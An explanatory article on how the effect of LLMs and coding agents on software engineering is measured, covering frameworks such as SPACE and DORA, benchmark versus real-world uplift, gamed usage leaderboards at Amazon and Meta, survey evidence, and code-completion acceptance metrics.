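# Measuring the effect of LLMs on software engineering, task by task

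## What is measured when an LLM helps with software work?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text, including program code, on request. Software developers use them to write code and, increasingly, for the work that comes before and after writing it. Employers who pay for these tools want to know whether their developers work faster or produce better software. The answer depends on which part of the work they examine and what they measure. For example, an LLM may write a piece of code in a minute, but the code may not be released any sooner if it then waits two days for a colleague to read it.

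### The life of a small feature

Suppose a clinic's patients want to move appointments through its online booking system instead of by telephone. An analyst first asks the stakeholders, here the receptionists and the clinic manager, how they handle such changes now, and learns that a freed slot must first go to people on the waiting list. An LLM can suggest questions, conduct part of the interview or summarise the transcript. The analyst then turns the answers into requirements, which are precise statements of what the software must do, for example "a patient may move an appointment until 24 hours before it starts". An LLM can draft these statements and flag gaps, such as a missing rule for what happens when two patients pick the same slot.

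A developer now writes the code, and an LLM can complete single lines, answer questions or produce the entire change. The feature also needs tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. LLMs can write many of these. Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before someone merges it into the project. An LLM can summarise the change for the reviewer or comment on likely faults. Release puts the merged code on the servers that patients use, and an LLM can write the release notes or the scripts that automate the release. Maintenance lasts as long as the clinic keeps the system. For example, someone has to fix the error that appears when the clocks change, and an LLM can search for the cause and propose a repair.

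Each of these steps has its own task-level metrics, which measure speed, quality or cost for one kind of work. For the interview, a natural metric is elicitation recall, the share of the project's true requirements that the interview uncovers. For review, it might be the hours until a colleague responds. A gain at one step may not show up in measures of the whole process. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures its engineering, reports that writing new code takes about 15% of an average developer's day, or 25 to 30% with testing and debugging. A tool that halved the time for writing new code and changed nothing else would therefore free about 7 or 8% of the day. For this reason, Microsoft's main measure of speed is the calendar time from the first planning of a feature until customers have it, including all the waiting.

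The kind of task matters too. For *Beyond the Commit* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues interviewed eleven developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. One developer said that writing tests or documentation used to take a day and could now take an hour. The interviewees found Copilot hard to use for improving old code, where most of the time goes into reading and deciding what to change.

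### Completion, chat and coding agents

Developers have had three kinds of LLM tool, and the thing to be measured has grown with each.

Inline completion was the first form of LLM help. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates Deep TabNine to July 2019 and GitHub Copilot to June 2021. These tools propose the next lines or a whole function while the developer types, and the developer accepts, adapts or ignores the proposal. The unit is a single suggestion, which is easy to count. The usual metric is the acceptance rate, which is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown.

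Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. They explain errors and write fragments of code in a conversation, and at first developers copied everything over by hand. The unit being measured is now a conversation, and it is much harder to tell from a log whether it succeeded. *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors with a chat function, could establish what developers did but not whether they achieved what they wanted.

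A coding agent is an LLM system that plans, edits files, runs code and tests, and returns a finished change. Programs that worked this way, such as AutoGPT, existed in 2023, but their models were too weak, and the best model at the time resolved only 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. Agents reliable enough for developers' everyday work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, arrived in 2025. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as changing from driver to reviewer. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) describes these tools using levels from older automation research. Code completion sits at the levels where the computer suggests and the human chooses. Agents move towards levels where the computer acts once a human approves, or acts without asking.

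When a developer uses an agent, the unit of measurement is a whole task, often a pull request, so the acceptance rate for single suggestions means little. Time spent typing also means much less, since the agent can work while the developer does something else. Product names don't reliably identify the kind of tool, because Copilot and the editor Cursor began with suggestions or chat and have since added agents. Results for "Copilot" from 2022 and 2026 may concern quite different ways of working, so each finding needs a date and a description of the kind of tool.

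### Value, effort and what stands in for them

Productivity is the ratio of output to input. For software, Wagner and Deissenboeck (2019), in *Defining Productivity in Software Engineering*, take the output to be the value of the software to its users or customers, and the input to be the effort of developing and maintaining it:

productivity = value of the software ÷ effort spent on it

This definition splits the productivity ratio into two questions. Effectiveness is whether the team built the right thing, with the functions and quality its purpose demands. Efficiency is whether the team spent no more effort than necessary. A team must be both effective and efficient to count as productive. Developers who finish a clinic's rescheduling page in a day but forget the waiting list have been efficient without being effective.

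The value of software is hard to observe. Much software is never sold, so it has no price, and revenue from software that is sold also depends on competitors and exchange rates. Wagner and Deissenboeck therefore propose judging software by how well it serves its stated purpose, which is sensible but requires human judgement each time. LLMs have widened the gap between the output firms can count and the value they want to measure. In one organisation covered by *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), AI-written code grew from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, about 45 times the earlier rate. The practitioner who reported this had no way to convert those lines into a monetary value.

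Wagner and Deissenboeck call inputs such as effort relatively easy to measure. That is true of a project's payroll but less true of a single task, because developers split their day among meetings, reviews and several half-finished changes, and thinking leaves no record. Coding agents make effort harder to measure, because the time until a change is ready, the minutes of human attention and the bill for the model can move in different directions.

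Researchers and managers use substitutes for what they want to know. A proxy is a countable substitute, such as the number of merged pull requests for useful output. Many proxies come from telemetry, data that tools record automatically, such as how many hours a change waited for review. Self-report is what developers say about their own speed, output or satisfaction. In the BNY Mellon survey of 2,989 respondents, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, yet around 60% estimated that it saved them less than an hour a week. The two answers correlated only weakly (r = 0.34), so a firm that asked only one of the questions could have reached a very favorable or a lukewarm conclusion, depending on which it asked.

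Researchers can also check telemetry and self-report against each other. Noda's *Measuring Developer Productivity* describes how Google's measurement team takes speed from logs, asks developers how fast they believe they are going, and follows up with diaries and interviews. For code review, the team looks at how long reviews take, how easy the process is and how good the feedback is.

A guardrail metric is a second measure, usually of quality, that a firm tracks to check that improving the first measure doesn't make something else worse. If the clinic's developers merge more changes per week, the number of booking failures would be a sensible guardrail. A guardrail can also measure people's well-being. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, while 78% of developers reported burnout.

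The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same work without the LLM, and it is the hardest concept to put into practice. If the rescheduling page took four days with a coding agent, the counterfactual is the time the same developer would have needed without one. Nobody can observe that time, so researchers estimate it from other people or other tasks. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, which assigns the LLM to people or tasks at random so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. A before-and-after comparison within one company is weaker because staff, projects and deadlines also change.

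### SPACE, DevEx and the DORA measures

Three frameworks recur in studies of developer productivity. They differ in what they were built to find out.

SPACE dates from February 2021 and is the work of Nicole Forsgren and five co-authors. Forsgren had helped to create the DORA measures of software delivery, and Engineering Enablement's *Five years later*, which one of the co-authors wrote, traces SPACE to her wish for something that addressed productivity more broadly. The letters stand for five dimensions:

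- Satisfaction and well-being: how fulfilled and healthy developers are.
- Performance: the outcome of the work, such as reliability or customer satisfaction.
- Activity: counts of actions and outputs, such as pull requests.
- Communication and collaboration: how people share knowledge and work together.
- Efficiency and flow: progress with few interruptions or delays.

SPACE recommends choosing metrics from at least three dimensions, including at least one measure of perception, rather than prescribing a fixed set. It also says that good metrics will sometimes conflict. Research on AI tools has only partly followed this advice. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a review by Mohamed and colleagues of 39 studies up to December 2024, in which about 90% covered at least two dimensions but only 15% covered more than three.

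DevEx, short for developer experience, has the narrower aim of finding friction in developers' daily work so that a firm can remove it. In *DevEx*, Noda, Storey and colleagues (2023) name three drivers. Feedback loops are the speed and quality of responses to what a developer does, such as test results and review comments. Cognitive load is the mental processing that a task requires. Flow state is full, energised immersion in the work. They pair a perception with a fact about the workflow for each driver, because the two can disagree. For example, reviews may come back quickly but still disrupt the people who keep interrupting their own work to write them.

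The DORA measures come from DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme that is now part of Google. It set out in 2014 to test whether good software delivery goes with good organisational performance. The measures describe a delivery process, not individual developers, and are best applied to one application or service at a time. *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) gives the current definitions.

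| Measure | Group | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Throughput | Time from committing a change to version control (the project's recorded history) until it runs in production |
| Deployment frequency | Throughput | Number of deployments in a given period, or the time between deployments |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Throughput | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and requires immediate intervention |
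| Change fail rate | Instability | Share of deployments that require immediate intervention afterwards, usually a rollback or an urgent fix |
| Deployment rework rate | Instability | Share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in production |

Older studies list four DORA metrics. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the programme renamed the recovery measure in 2023 and narrowed it to exclude failures with external causes, such as a data-centre outage, then added the rework rate in 2024. Two papers that report "DORA metrics" may therefore measure different things.

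All three frameworks predate the widespread use of coding agents, and some of their measures suit agents poorly. Change lead time starts at the commit, so it stays the same when an agent cuts the time spent writing a feature before that point from three days to three hours. Activity counts can instead exaggerate the effect, since one developer with many agents can open an enormous number of pull requests. The researchers who created SPACE, looking back in 2026, thought that its five dimensions had held up, but wanted more attention to trust, to the loss of skills and to whether teams still understand code that AI wrote. Forsgren has gone further, saying that measuring developer experience in the age of AI needs new frameworks (quoted by Stephens, 2025, in *DORA 2025*).

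### Benchmark scores and effects on work

Benchmarks measure how well a model performs tasks alone, which is separate from how much it changes the work of the people who use it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. HumanEval (2021) consists of 164 short Python problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported issues from twelve real Python projects, and for each issue the model must change the code so that it passes the project's tests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, treats such scores as evidence of capability under favourable conditions, not of reliability in production.

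Uplift is the factor or percentage by which AI raises the speed or value of people's work. Speed and value need separate figures because a team that works twice as fast may spend the time it saves on less important features. Estimating either requires people, real work and a comparison with how the work would have gone without AI, and a benchmark has none of these. Reiter's *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* compares SWE-bench with a 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues, in which 26 engineers used Copilot on their own projects and saved about a third of the time on the tasks where they used it. That study covered documentation and debugging as well as coding. SWE-bench tests whether the code works, but not whether it is secure, fast or easy for the next developer to understand.

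Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, consider more than whether a change passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that they would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result is a reason to read benchmark scores with caution but does not establish a limit on what agents can do.

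A more direct comparison became possible in June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% against Fable's 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared changes in the share of pull requests merged within seven days between 297 Fable users who worked with the coding agent Claude Code and 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The comparison assumes that this share would have changed in parallel in both groups without the suspension. Access to Fable raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect. Across five ordinary model upgrades, the same share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9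 to +0.2).

Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. The data also fit the explanation that the merge rate had little room to rise, since over 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged before Fable appeared. In a sample of 2,019, the developer who opened the pull request did 95% of the merges. A merge under those conditions shows that a developer considered the work finished, but it doesn't measure how many hours the better model saved. Because the comparison was between two strong models, it also doesn't show how much either one adds over working without AI.

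## Why do the usual productivity measures mislead?

Companies can easily count merged pull requests, which Hua used to compare two models, from their ordinary records. They can also count lines of code, commits and completed story points and, since the arrival of LLMs, AI usage and the share of code written by AI. The older counts were always rough proxies, but when people had to write all the code, nobody could raise them much without doing a lot of work. An LLM removes most of that work, so the counts can now rise steeply while the value delivered stays the same. Many firms have found no good replacement. In a survey of more than 700 engineering professionals by Multitudes, a company that sells engineering analytics, 75% struggled to measure AI's impact, according to LeadDev's *The struggle to prove AI productivity gains* (2026).

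### Lines of code, commits and merged pull requests

Lines of code measure how much program text exists, or how much of it people added or changed in a given period. Suppose two screens of the clinic's booking system need the rule that offers a freed slot to the waiting list. One developer writes the rule once, in 40 lines that both screens share. Another accepts two generated copies of 60 lines each. The shared version is better because anyone who changes the rule later has only one place to edit, yet the second developer is credited with 120 lines and the first with 40. LeadDev also points out that AI sometimes produces a more compact solution, in which case the count falls although the code has improved. Line counts are still useful for predicting a team's review load, since a reviewer needs longer for 2,000 changed lines than for 50.

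The number of commits (changes recorded in version control) depends on developers' habits as much as on their output. McKinsey's 2023 article *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* warns that developers can raise their count by submitting smaller changes more often. A coding agent that commits after every small step may raise it without anyone intending to. Chen and colleagues add that commit frequency does not capture how long a task took or how long reviewers spent on it. Commits are still valuable as a dated record. They help a team find the change that introduced a fault, and DORA's change lead time starts from them.

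Merged pull requests are a stronger proxy, because someone has to decide that the change belongs in the project. This check is weaker when the author of the pull request makes that decision, as was nearly always the case in Hua's sample. With an LLM, a developer can easily split one feature into five pull requests. A developer can also merge a flawed change and then two repairs, producing three pull requests when careful work would have produced one.

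One person's use of AI may create work for colleagues. Toby Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had told staff that embracing AI was a baseline expectation. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he complained of "slop grenades", his term for AI-generated emails and code that leave other people with more to review. Lauren Peate, the head of Multitudes, told LeadDev that teams can fall back on counting shipped pull requests when they cannot count units of customer value, such as features. She would also track incidents and bug reports as guardrail metrics.

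### Story points

Story points are a team's own estimate of how much effort a task will take compared with other tasks. The clinic's developers might give 2 points to a new reminder message and 8 to the rescheduling page. If they usually complete 20 points in two weeks, they plan about 20 for the next two. Because points reflect only expected effort, the rescheduling page counts for 8 even if no patient ever uses it.

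Suppose an LLM halves the time every task takes. A team that keeps its old estimates will complete twice as many story points, whether or not the extra features matter to anyone. If the team lowers its estimates to match, it will complete about 20 points as before, and its records will show no gain in speed. Both ways of estimating are reasonable because a story point has no fixed unit, so it is unreliable to compare points between teams or before and after a new tool arrives. Story points can still help one team plan its next few weeks. McKinsey regards completed story points as a possible sign of how well an organisation works, but one that needs further investigation before it leads to an improvement.

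### AI usage and AI-written share

Usage measures include the number of developers who use an AI tool each week and the number of tokens they consume. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they average about four characters each, according to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). These figures measure adoption and cost, but they are the easiest to inflate, because a developer only has to give an agent unnecessary work. An agent that makes ten failed attempts at a repair will also use more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try.

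Companies still need usage data to control costs. Osmonbekov cites a report in *Axios* that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. Peate also recommends recording the date of each change in AI tools, so that before-and-after comparisons have a definite starting point.

The AI-written share is the amount of code written by AI divided by all code written in the same period. Anthropic stated in a securities filing, which Infobae reported in October 2026, that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure shows that Anthropic's engineers have handed over most of the writing. It does not show how much time they saved, because very different changes produce the same share. The following numbers are invented:

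| Situation | Lines written by people | Lines written by AI | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| AI replaces human writing | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| AI adds to human writing | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

When AI replaces human writing, developers type far less but may spend the saved time on instructions and review. When it adds to human writing, they save no writing time, and any benefit has to come from the 9,000 extra lines. Anthropic's filing also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, so AI has done more there than replace typing. But this second figure also measures the volume of code, so it has all the faults of line counts.

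The share also depends on the rule for assigning authorship when, for example, a developer rewrites half of a generated function. An organisation can use the share to see how much of the writing developers delegate, which code needs closer review, and where staff may no longer know their own system well.

### Goodhart's law at Amazon and Meta

Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). For example, when nobody monitors token use, developers mostly use an AI tool when they expect it to help, so heavy use may well go together with useful work. Once managers reward token use, developers have a reason to use the tool even when it doesn't help, so token use rises and becomes a less reliable sign of useful work.

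Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and an internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI-assisted development platform. Some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, according to Osmonbekov, who connects the closure with concern about unnecessary computing costs.

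Amazon's official announcement gave another reason, that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that cheating and expense were behind the decision, and some admitted to cheating. One had cheated after managers said the employee wasn't using AI enough. Fear that managers are watching a number can evidently be enough to make employees treat it as a target. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers watched it anyway, according to Fortune.

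An employee at Meta built a similar ranking, "Claudeonomics", which covered roughly 85,000 workers and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Recorded use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Fortune reported that the ranking went offline in April 2026, two days after news of it broke. The total measures how much people used AI, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of that use was waste.

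Amazon has since moved to "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is useful. This comes closer to measuring value, but someone must define "useful", and developers could learn to game that definition too.

Amazon has not given up the older counts either. In a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called token use, tool adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned against making them targets, but also wrote that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. Such a correlation can arise because AI makes teams more productive, but also because strong teams adopt new tools earlier. The memo's practical advice applies in either case. As Osmonbekov reports, managers should look at the people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use, ask the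 light users why they use it so little and check whether the heavy users' output is rising accordingly. If an engineer's work does not benefit from AI, managers should treat that as a finding and not fault the engineer for it.

### The dispute over McKinsey's claim

In their 2023 article, McKinsey's consultants argued that companies can measure developer productivity, down to the individual, with surveys and data they already have. They built on DORA and SPACE and added measures such as the share of time developers spend coding, building and testing, as opposed to integrating and releasing software. The most contentious addition was "contribution analysis", which takes records of completed work from a task-tracking tool such as Jira, adjusts them with a proprietary algorithm and estimates what each person contributes to the team. Nearly 20 companies had adopted the approach, and the consultants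 reported improvements including a 20 to 30% drop in customer-reported defects. They gave no comparison with similar companies that hadn't adopted it, so the figures don't establish that measurement caused the improvements.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, and Kent Beck, the creator of Extreme Programming, replied in *Measuring developer productivity? A response to McKinsey* (2023). They describe software work as a chain from effort through output and outcome to impact. For the clinic, the effort is the days spent planning and coding, and the output is the rescheduling page. The outcome is that patients move their appointments online, and the impact is that receptionists spend less time on the phone. Orosz and Beck objected that McKinsey's own measures concentrate on effort and output, which developers can raise without helping customers. They would rather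 hold teams responsible for outcomes and impact.

Beck added an example from Facebook, where developer surveys at first gave honest and useful feedback. The scores later became part of managers' evaluations, and some managers began to bargain with their staff for better ratings. Goodhart's law therefore applies to self-reported data as well as to telemetry.

Both sides reject lines of code and commit counts as simple measures of productivity, and the consultants also consider deployment frequency useless for judging individuals. The two sides still disagree about whether an adjusted record of tasks is any safer. One of McKinsey's examples is a reason to doubt that it is. A company found that its most talented developers spent a lot of time in design sessions and on coordination between teams, and it changed their roles so that they could code more. In a task tracker, whoever completes a task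 gets the credit, and the colleague whose design made it simple can easily get none. Coding agents strengthen this objection. Peate told LeadDev that in some organisations the hardest part is now deciding what to build.

Orosz and Beck's alternative can be hard to use in practice because outcomes can arrive late, and it is difficult to separate the effect of one cause from everything else that changed in the meantime. Terkowitz gives these reasons to explain why Amazon sometimes falls back on input metrics.

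### What 45 papers measured

Researchers have not settled on a measure either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants, 26 of them peer-reviewed. The first phase of the review gathered 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly, and the second added 18 on related outcomes that fit the SPACE framework, such as satisfaction. The review uses "marker" for anything a study takes as a sign of productivity, from seconds spent on a task to a theme in interviews.

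They found 187 distinct markers, but the median paper in each phase used only five. Time was the most common category, but even "task completion time" had several meanings. Some researchers measured it directly, while others asked developers to estimate a percentage or to agree or disagree with a statement. Readers can usually compare such results by direction, faster or slower, but not by amount. Well-being appeared in only three papers, all in the second phase, so the research explicitly about productivity had left it out.

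The 27 explicit productivity papers contained 167 results that the reviewers could classify as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The table divides these results by whether developers perceived the effect or researchers measured it objectively, and by how the papers reported it.

| Type of result | Number | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
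| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 1.3% |
| Tendency described in words | 54 | 81.5% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Proportion of responses | 37 | 56.8% | 0% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| Statistically tested | 76 | 53.9% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 1.3% |

Part of the gap between perceived and objective results may come from the questions developers are asked. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or become slower, and you can't tell which from the answer. Developers can also be wrong about their speed, as they were in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR.

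The objective figure is biased in the other direction. Wittig and colleagues coded statistical results by significance, so they may have counted a real gain as neutral if the study was too small to detect it. The 54.5% is therefore not the proportion of cases in which AI helped.

The difference between perceived and objective results was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test treats all results as independent, even though some papers supplied several. The reviewers therefore call their tests exploratory. They also found that five of the eight results on how developers judged the AI were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output, although the literature generally reports gains.

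A further obstacle to comparison is confounders, meaning circumstances other than the tool that may explain a result. The review lists 44 of them, but only 15 of the 27 papers discussed any, and one paper accounts for 21. The most frequent were:

- developer experience (six papers)
- experience with AI tools (four)
- complexity of the project or task (four)
- involvement in the project (two)
- the way developers used the tool (two)
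- how often they used it (two)

The other 38 appeared once each, including programming skill, prompting behaviour and the speed of the AI's output. Some items change the size of the effect more than they distort a comparison. For instance, the same tool may be helpful on one job and useless on another because the tasks differ in complexity. Other items, such as the accuracy of the AI's output, served as confounders in some papers and as results in others.

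Most of this evidence predates the everyday use of coding agents. The reviewers excluded work from before 2023, and their search terms included "ChatGPT", "Copilot", "coding assistant" and "chatbot" but not "agent". Their percentages mainly describe completion and chat tools.

### Satisfaction and time saved at BNY Mellon

In the BNY Mellon survey, most respondents were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but most also reported only small time savings. Of the roughly 8,000 engineers who took the bank's wider survey, only 2,989 answered the Copilot questions, because engineers chose whether those questions applied to them. Some Copilot users may have skipped them.

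Among the 2,754 people who answered both questions, satisfaction correlated only weakly with time saved (r = 0.34), so in a linear model one answer accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they saved no more than 30 minutes a week, and over 100 saved at least two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. Chen and colleagues also considered acceptance rates, which do not rely on self-report, but could not obtain them reliably for all engineers.

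Their eleven interviews help to explain how someone can like a tool that saves little time. The researchers drew six factors from them:

| Factor | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Developers interrupt colleagues and search the web less often. |
| Frustration and cognitive load | Copilot takes over some mental effort, but may need four or five attempts to give a correct answer. |
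| Rate and quality of task completion | Speed matters, but so do the importance of the work and its benefit to the company. |
| Ease of peer review | Summaries help senior reviewers, while poorly understood code from junior developers costs them time. |
| Technical expertise | Developers can look up unfamiliar topics, but beginners may accept code without learning how it works. |
| Ownership of work | People who wrote the code themselves know where to look when it fails. |

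A single average for "time saved with Copilot" would hide how its benefits and drawbacks vary by use case. For new features, interviewees expected Copilot to reduce frustration and development time, but worried that junior developers would lose expertise and ownership. With existing code, the difficulties affected both task completion and review, and one manager estimated that reading takes up 70 to 80% of the time on such work. For tests and documentation, Copilot also reduced frustration, though one developer stressed that someone still has to think through which situations the tests should cover.

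According to Chen and colleagues, neither SPACE nor DORA explicitly covers self-sufficiency, expertise or ownership. Activity counts don't capture them either. A team could merge more changes every month while fewer of its members can repair the system. The study's eleven interviews at one bank can show that developers have this concern, but not how common or serious the problem is. The study looked at Copilot and did not cover agents, but the researchers expect agents to have stronger long-term effects because agents work more autonomously.

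### Atlassian's fall from 68% to 26%

In Atlassian's annual survey of developers, the share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. The fall in reported time savings is surprising because coding agents became much more capable over that year.

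The drop of 42 percentage points would show a real decline only if Atlassian had put the same question to a similar group both times. The 2025 survey covered 3,500 developers and managers in six countries (Atlassian, 2025). The mix of roles matters because the 2026 results show that engineering leaders spend more time than developers managing and correcting AI output. A different proportion of managers, other countries or a reworded question could each shift the percentage without any change in the time people save. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 survey matches the earlier one on these points, so the drop is weak evidence of a trend.

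Even with identical samples, respondents may have changed the baseline they used to estimate time savings. In 2025 many could still remember doing the same work without AI. A year later, some may have compared the newest agent with the previous one, or no longer known how long a task would take by hand. They would then report smaller savings even if the total benefit had grown. The 2025 estimates may also have been too high, or checking AI output may since have taken up some of the time saved.

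Most respondents at BNY Mellon said Copilot saved them less than one hour a week, while most respondents to Atlassian's 2025 survey said AI saved them ten hours or more. The tools, employers and questions differed, but a gap this large makes self-reported hours a poor basis for calculating what an organisation gains.

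## How is AI code completion measured?

Survey estimates of the hours saved vary so much that telemetry seems a safer basis, and code completion produces a lot of it. The editor can log when a suggestion appears, whether the developer accepts it, and whether an accepted suggestion stays in the file. Most measures of completion are ratios between the counts at two of these stages.

### From a keystroke to a kept suggestion

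Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues defined these points for GitHub Copilot, their employer's product, in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022). A developer at the clinic might type the first line of a function that finds the next free slot, then pause.

1. **Opportunity.** The plugin's rules pick out the pause as a place where a suggestion might fit, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word.
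2. **Shown.** The plugin sends the surrounding code to the model, and the model's proposal appears in grey after the cursor. Many opportunities never get this far, often because the developer has already typed on.
3. **Accepted.** The developer presses Tab, and the proposal becomes part of the file.
4. **Unchanged or mostly unchanged.** After 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, the plugin compares the code with what the developer accepted. "Unchanged" means an exact match. "Mostly unchanged" allows an edit distance below 33%.

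Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, given here as a percentage of the suggestion's length. If the developer replaces 6 characters of a 60-character suggestion, the distance is 10%, so the suggestion counts as "mostly unchanged" but not as "unchanged".

The main measures are based on these events. The last column uses average counts per person for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022.

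| Measure | Formula | Copilot, early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown rate | shown ÷ opportunities | 1,872 ÷ 13,085 = 14% |
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ shown | 504 ÷ 1,872 = 27% |
| Persistence rate, 30 seconds | unchanged ÷ accepted | 329 ÷ 504 = 65% |
| Persistence rate, 600 seconds | unchanged ÷ accepted | 241 ÷ 504 = 48% |
| Fuzzy persistence rate, 600 seconds | mostly unchanged ÷ accepted | 382 ÷ 504 = 76% |
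| Accepted characters per active hour | accepted characters ÷ hours with the editor and plugin in use | 25,870 ÷ 77.1 = 336 |

Each rate covers only the suggestions that passed the previous step. Of 13,085 opportunities, 241 (less than 2%) led to a suggestion that was still intact ten minutes later.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which of these measures best reflects how productive developers feel. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage data. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers used the average of the ratings as a productivity score.

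The acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24. The square of 0.24 is 0.058, so in a linear model the acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. The share of shown suggestions that developers accepted and left mostly unchanged for 30 seconds had a correlation nearly as high, at 0.23. The correlation for accepted characters per active hour was 0.16, and the persistence rate at 600 seconds had no correlation with the score.

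This surprised the researchers, who had reasoned that developers waste time both reading and deleting a suggestion they don't keep. They concluded that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful template. Pressing Tab may also feel like progress, whatever happens to the code afterwards. The data can't separate the two explanations because the study measured how productive developers felt, not how much they produced. A measure that followed real output more closely might even have done worse in this comparison. The paper mentions an earlier experiment in which 25 participants liked Copilot although it had no measurable effect on how long their tasks took.

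Later work has tended to overstate the finding. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) and *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) both cite it as a strong correlation. Both papers come from JetBrains, which makes code editors, and use acceptance rate to evaluate the company's completion tools.

### Raising the rate by hiding suggestions

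Suppose a tool shows the clinic's developers 600 suggestions in a week and they accept 162, or 27%. The vendor then keeps the same model but adds a filter that hides the suggestions developers seem least likely to accept. The tool now shows 300 suggestions a week, and developers accept 120, or 40%. The acceptance rate has risen by 13 percentage points, but the number of accepted suggestions has fallen by about a quarter.

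The filter may still be a good idea, because developers also spend time reading suggestions they don't want. The next table continues the invented example, on the assumption that each accepted suggestion saves eight seconds of typing.

| | 600 shown | 300 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 162 | 120 |
| Acceptance rate | 27% | 40% |
| Typing time saved | 1,296 seconds | 960 seconds |
| Net saving if reading takes 1 second per suggestion | 696 seconds | 660 seconds |
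| Net saving if reading takes 2 seconds per suggestion | 96 seconds | 360 seconds |

The filter loses a little time with fast readers and nearly quadruples the saving with slower readers. The acceptance rate is 40% in both cases, so a manager can't use it to tell which has happened.

Vendors make this trade-off deliberately. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company behind the editor Cursor trains its completion model with rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Different rewards would change this threshold and the acceptance rate.

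Cursor's new model in 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers doing the same amount of coding would accept about as many suggestions as before. They would benefit from fewer interruptions, but they wouldn't get 28% more help.

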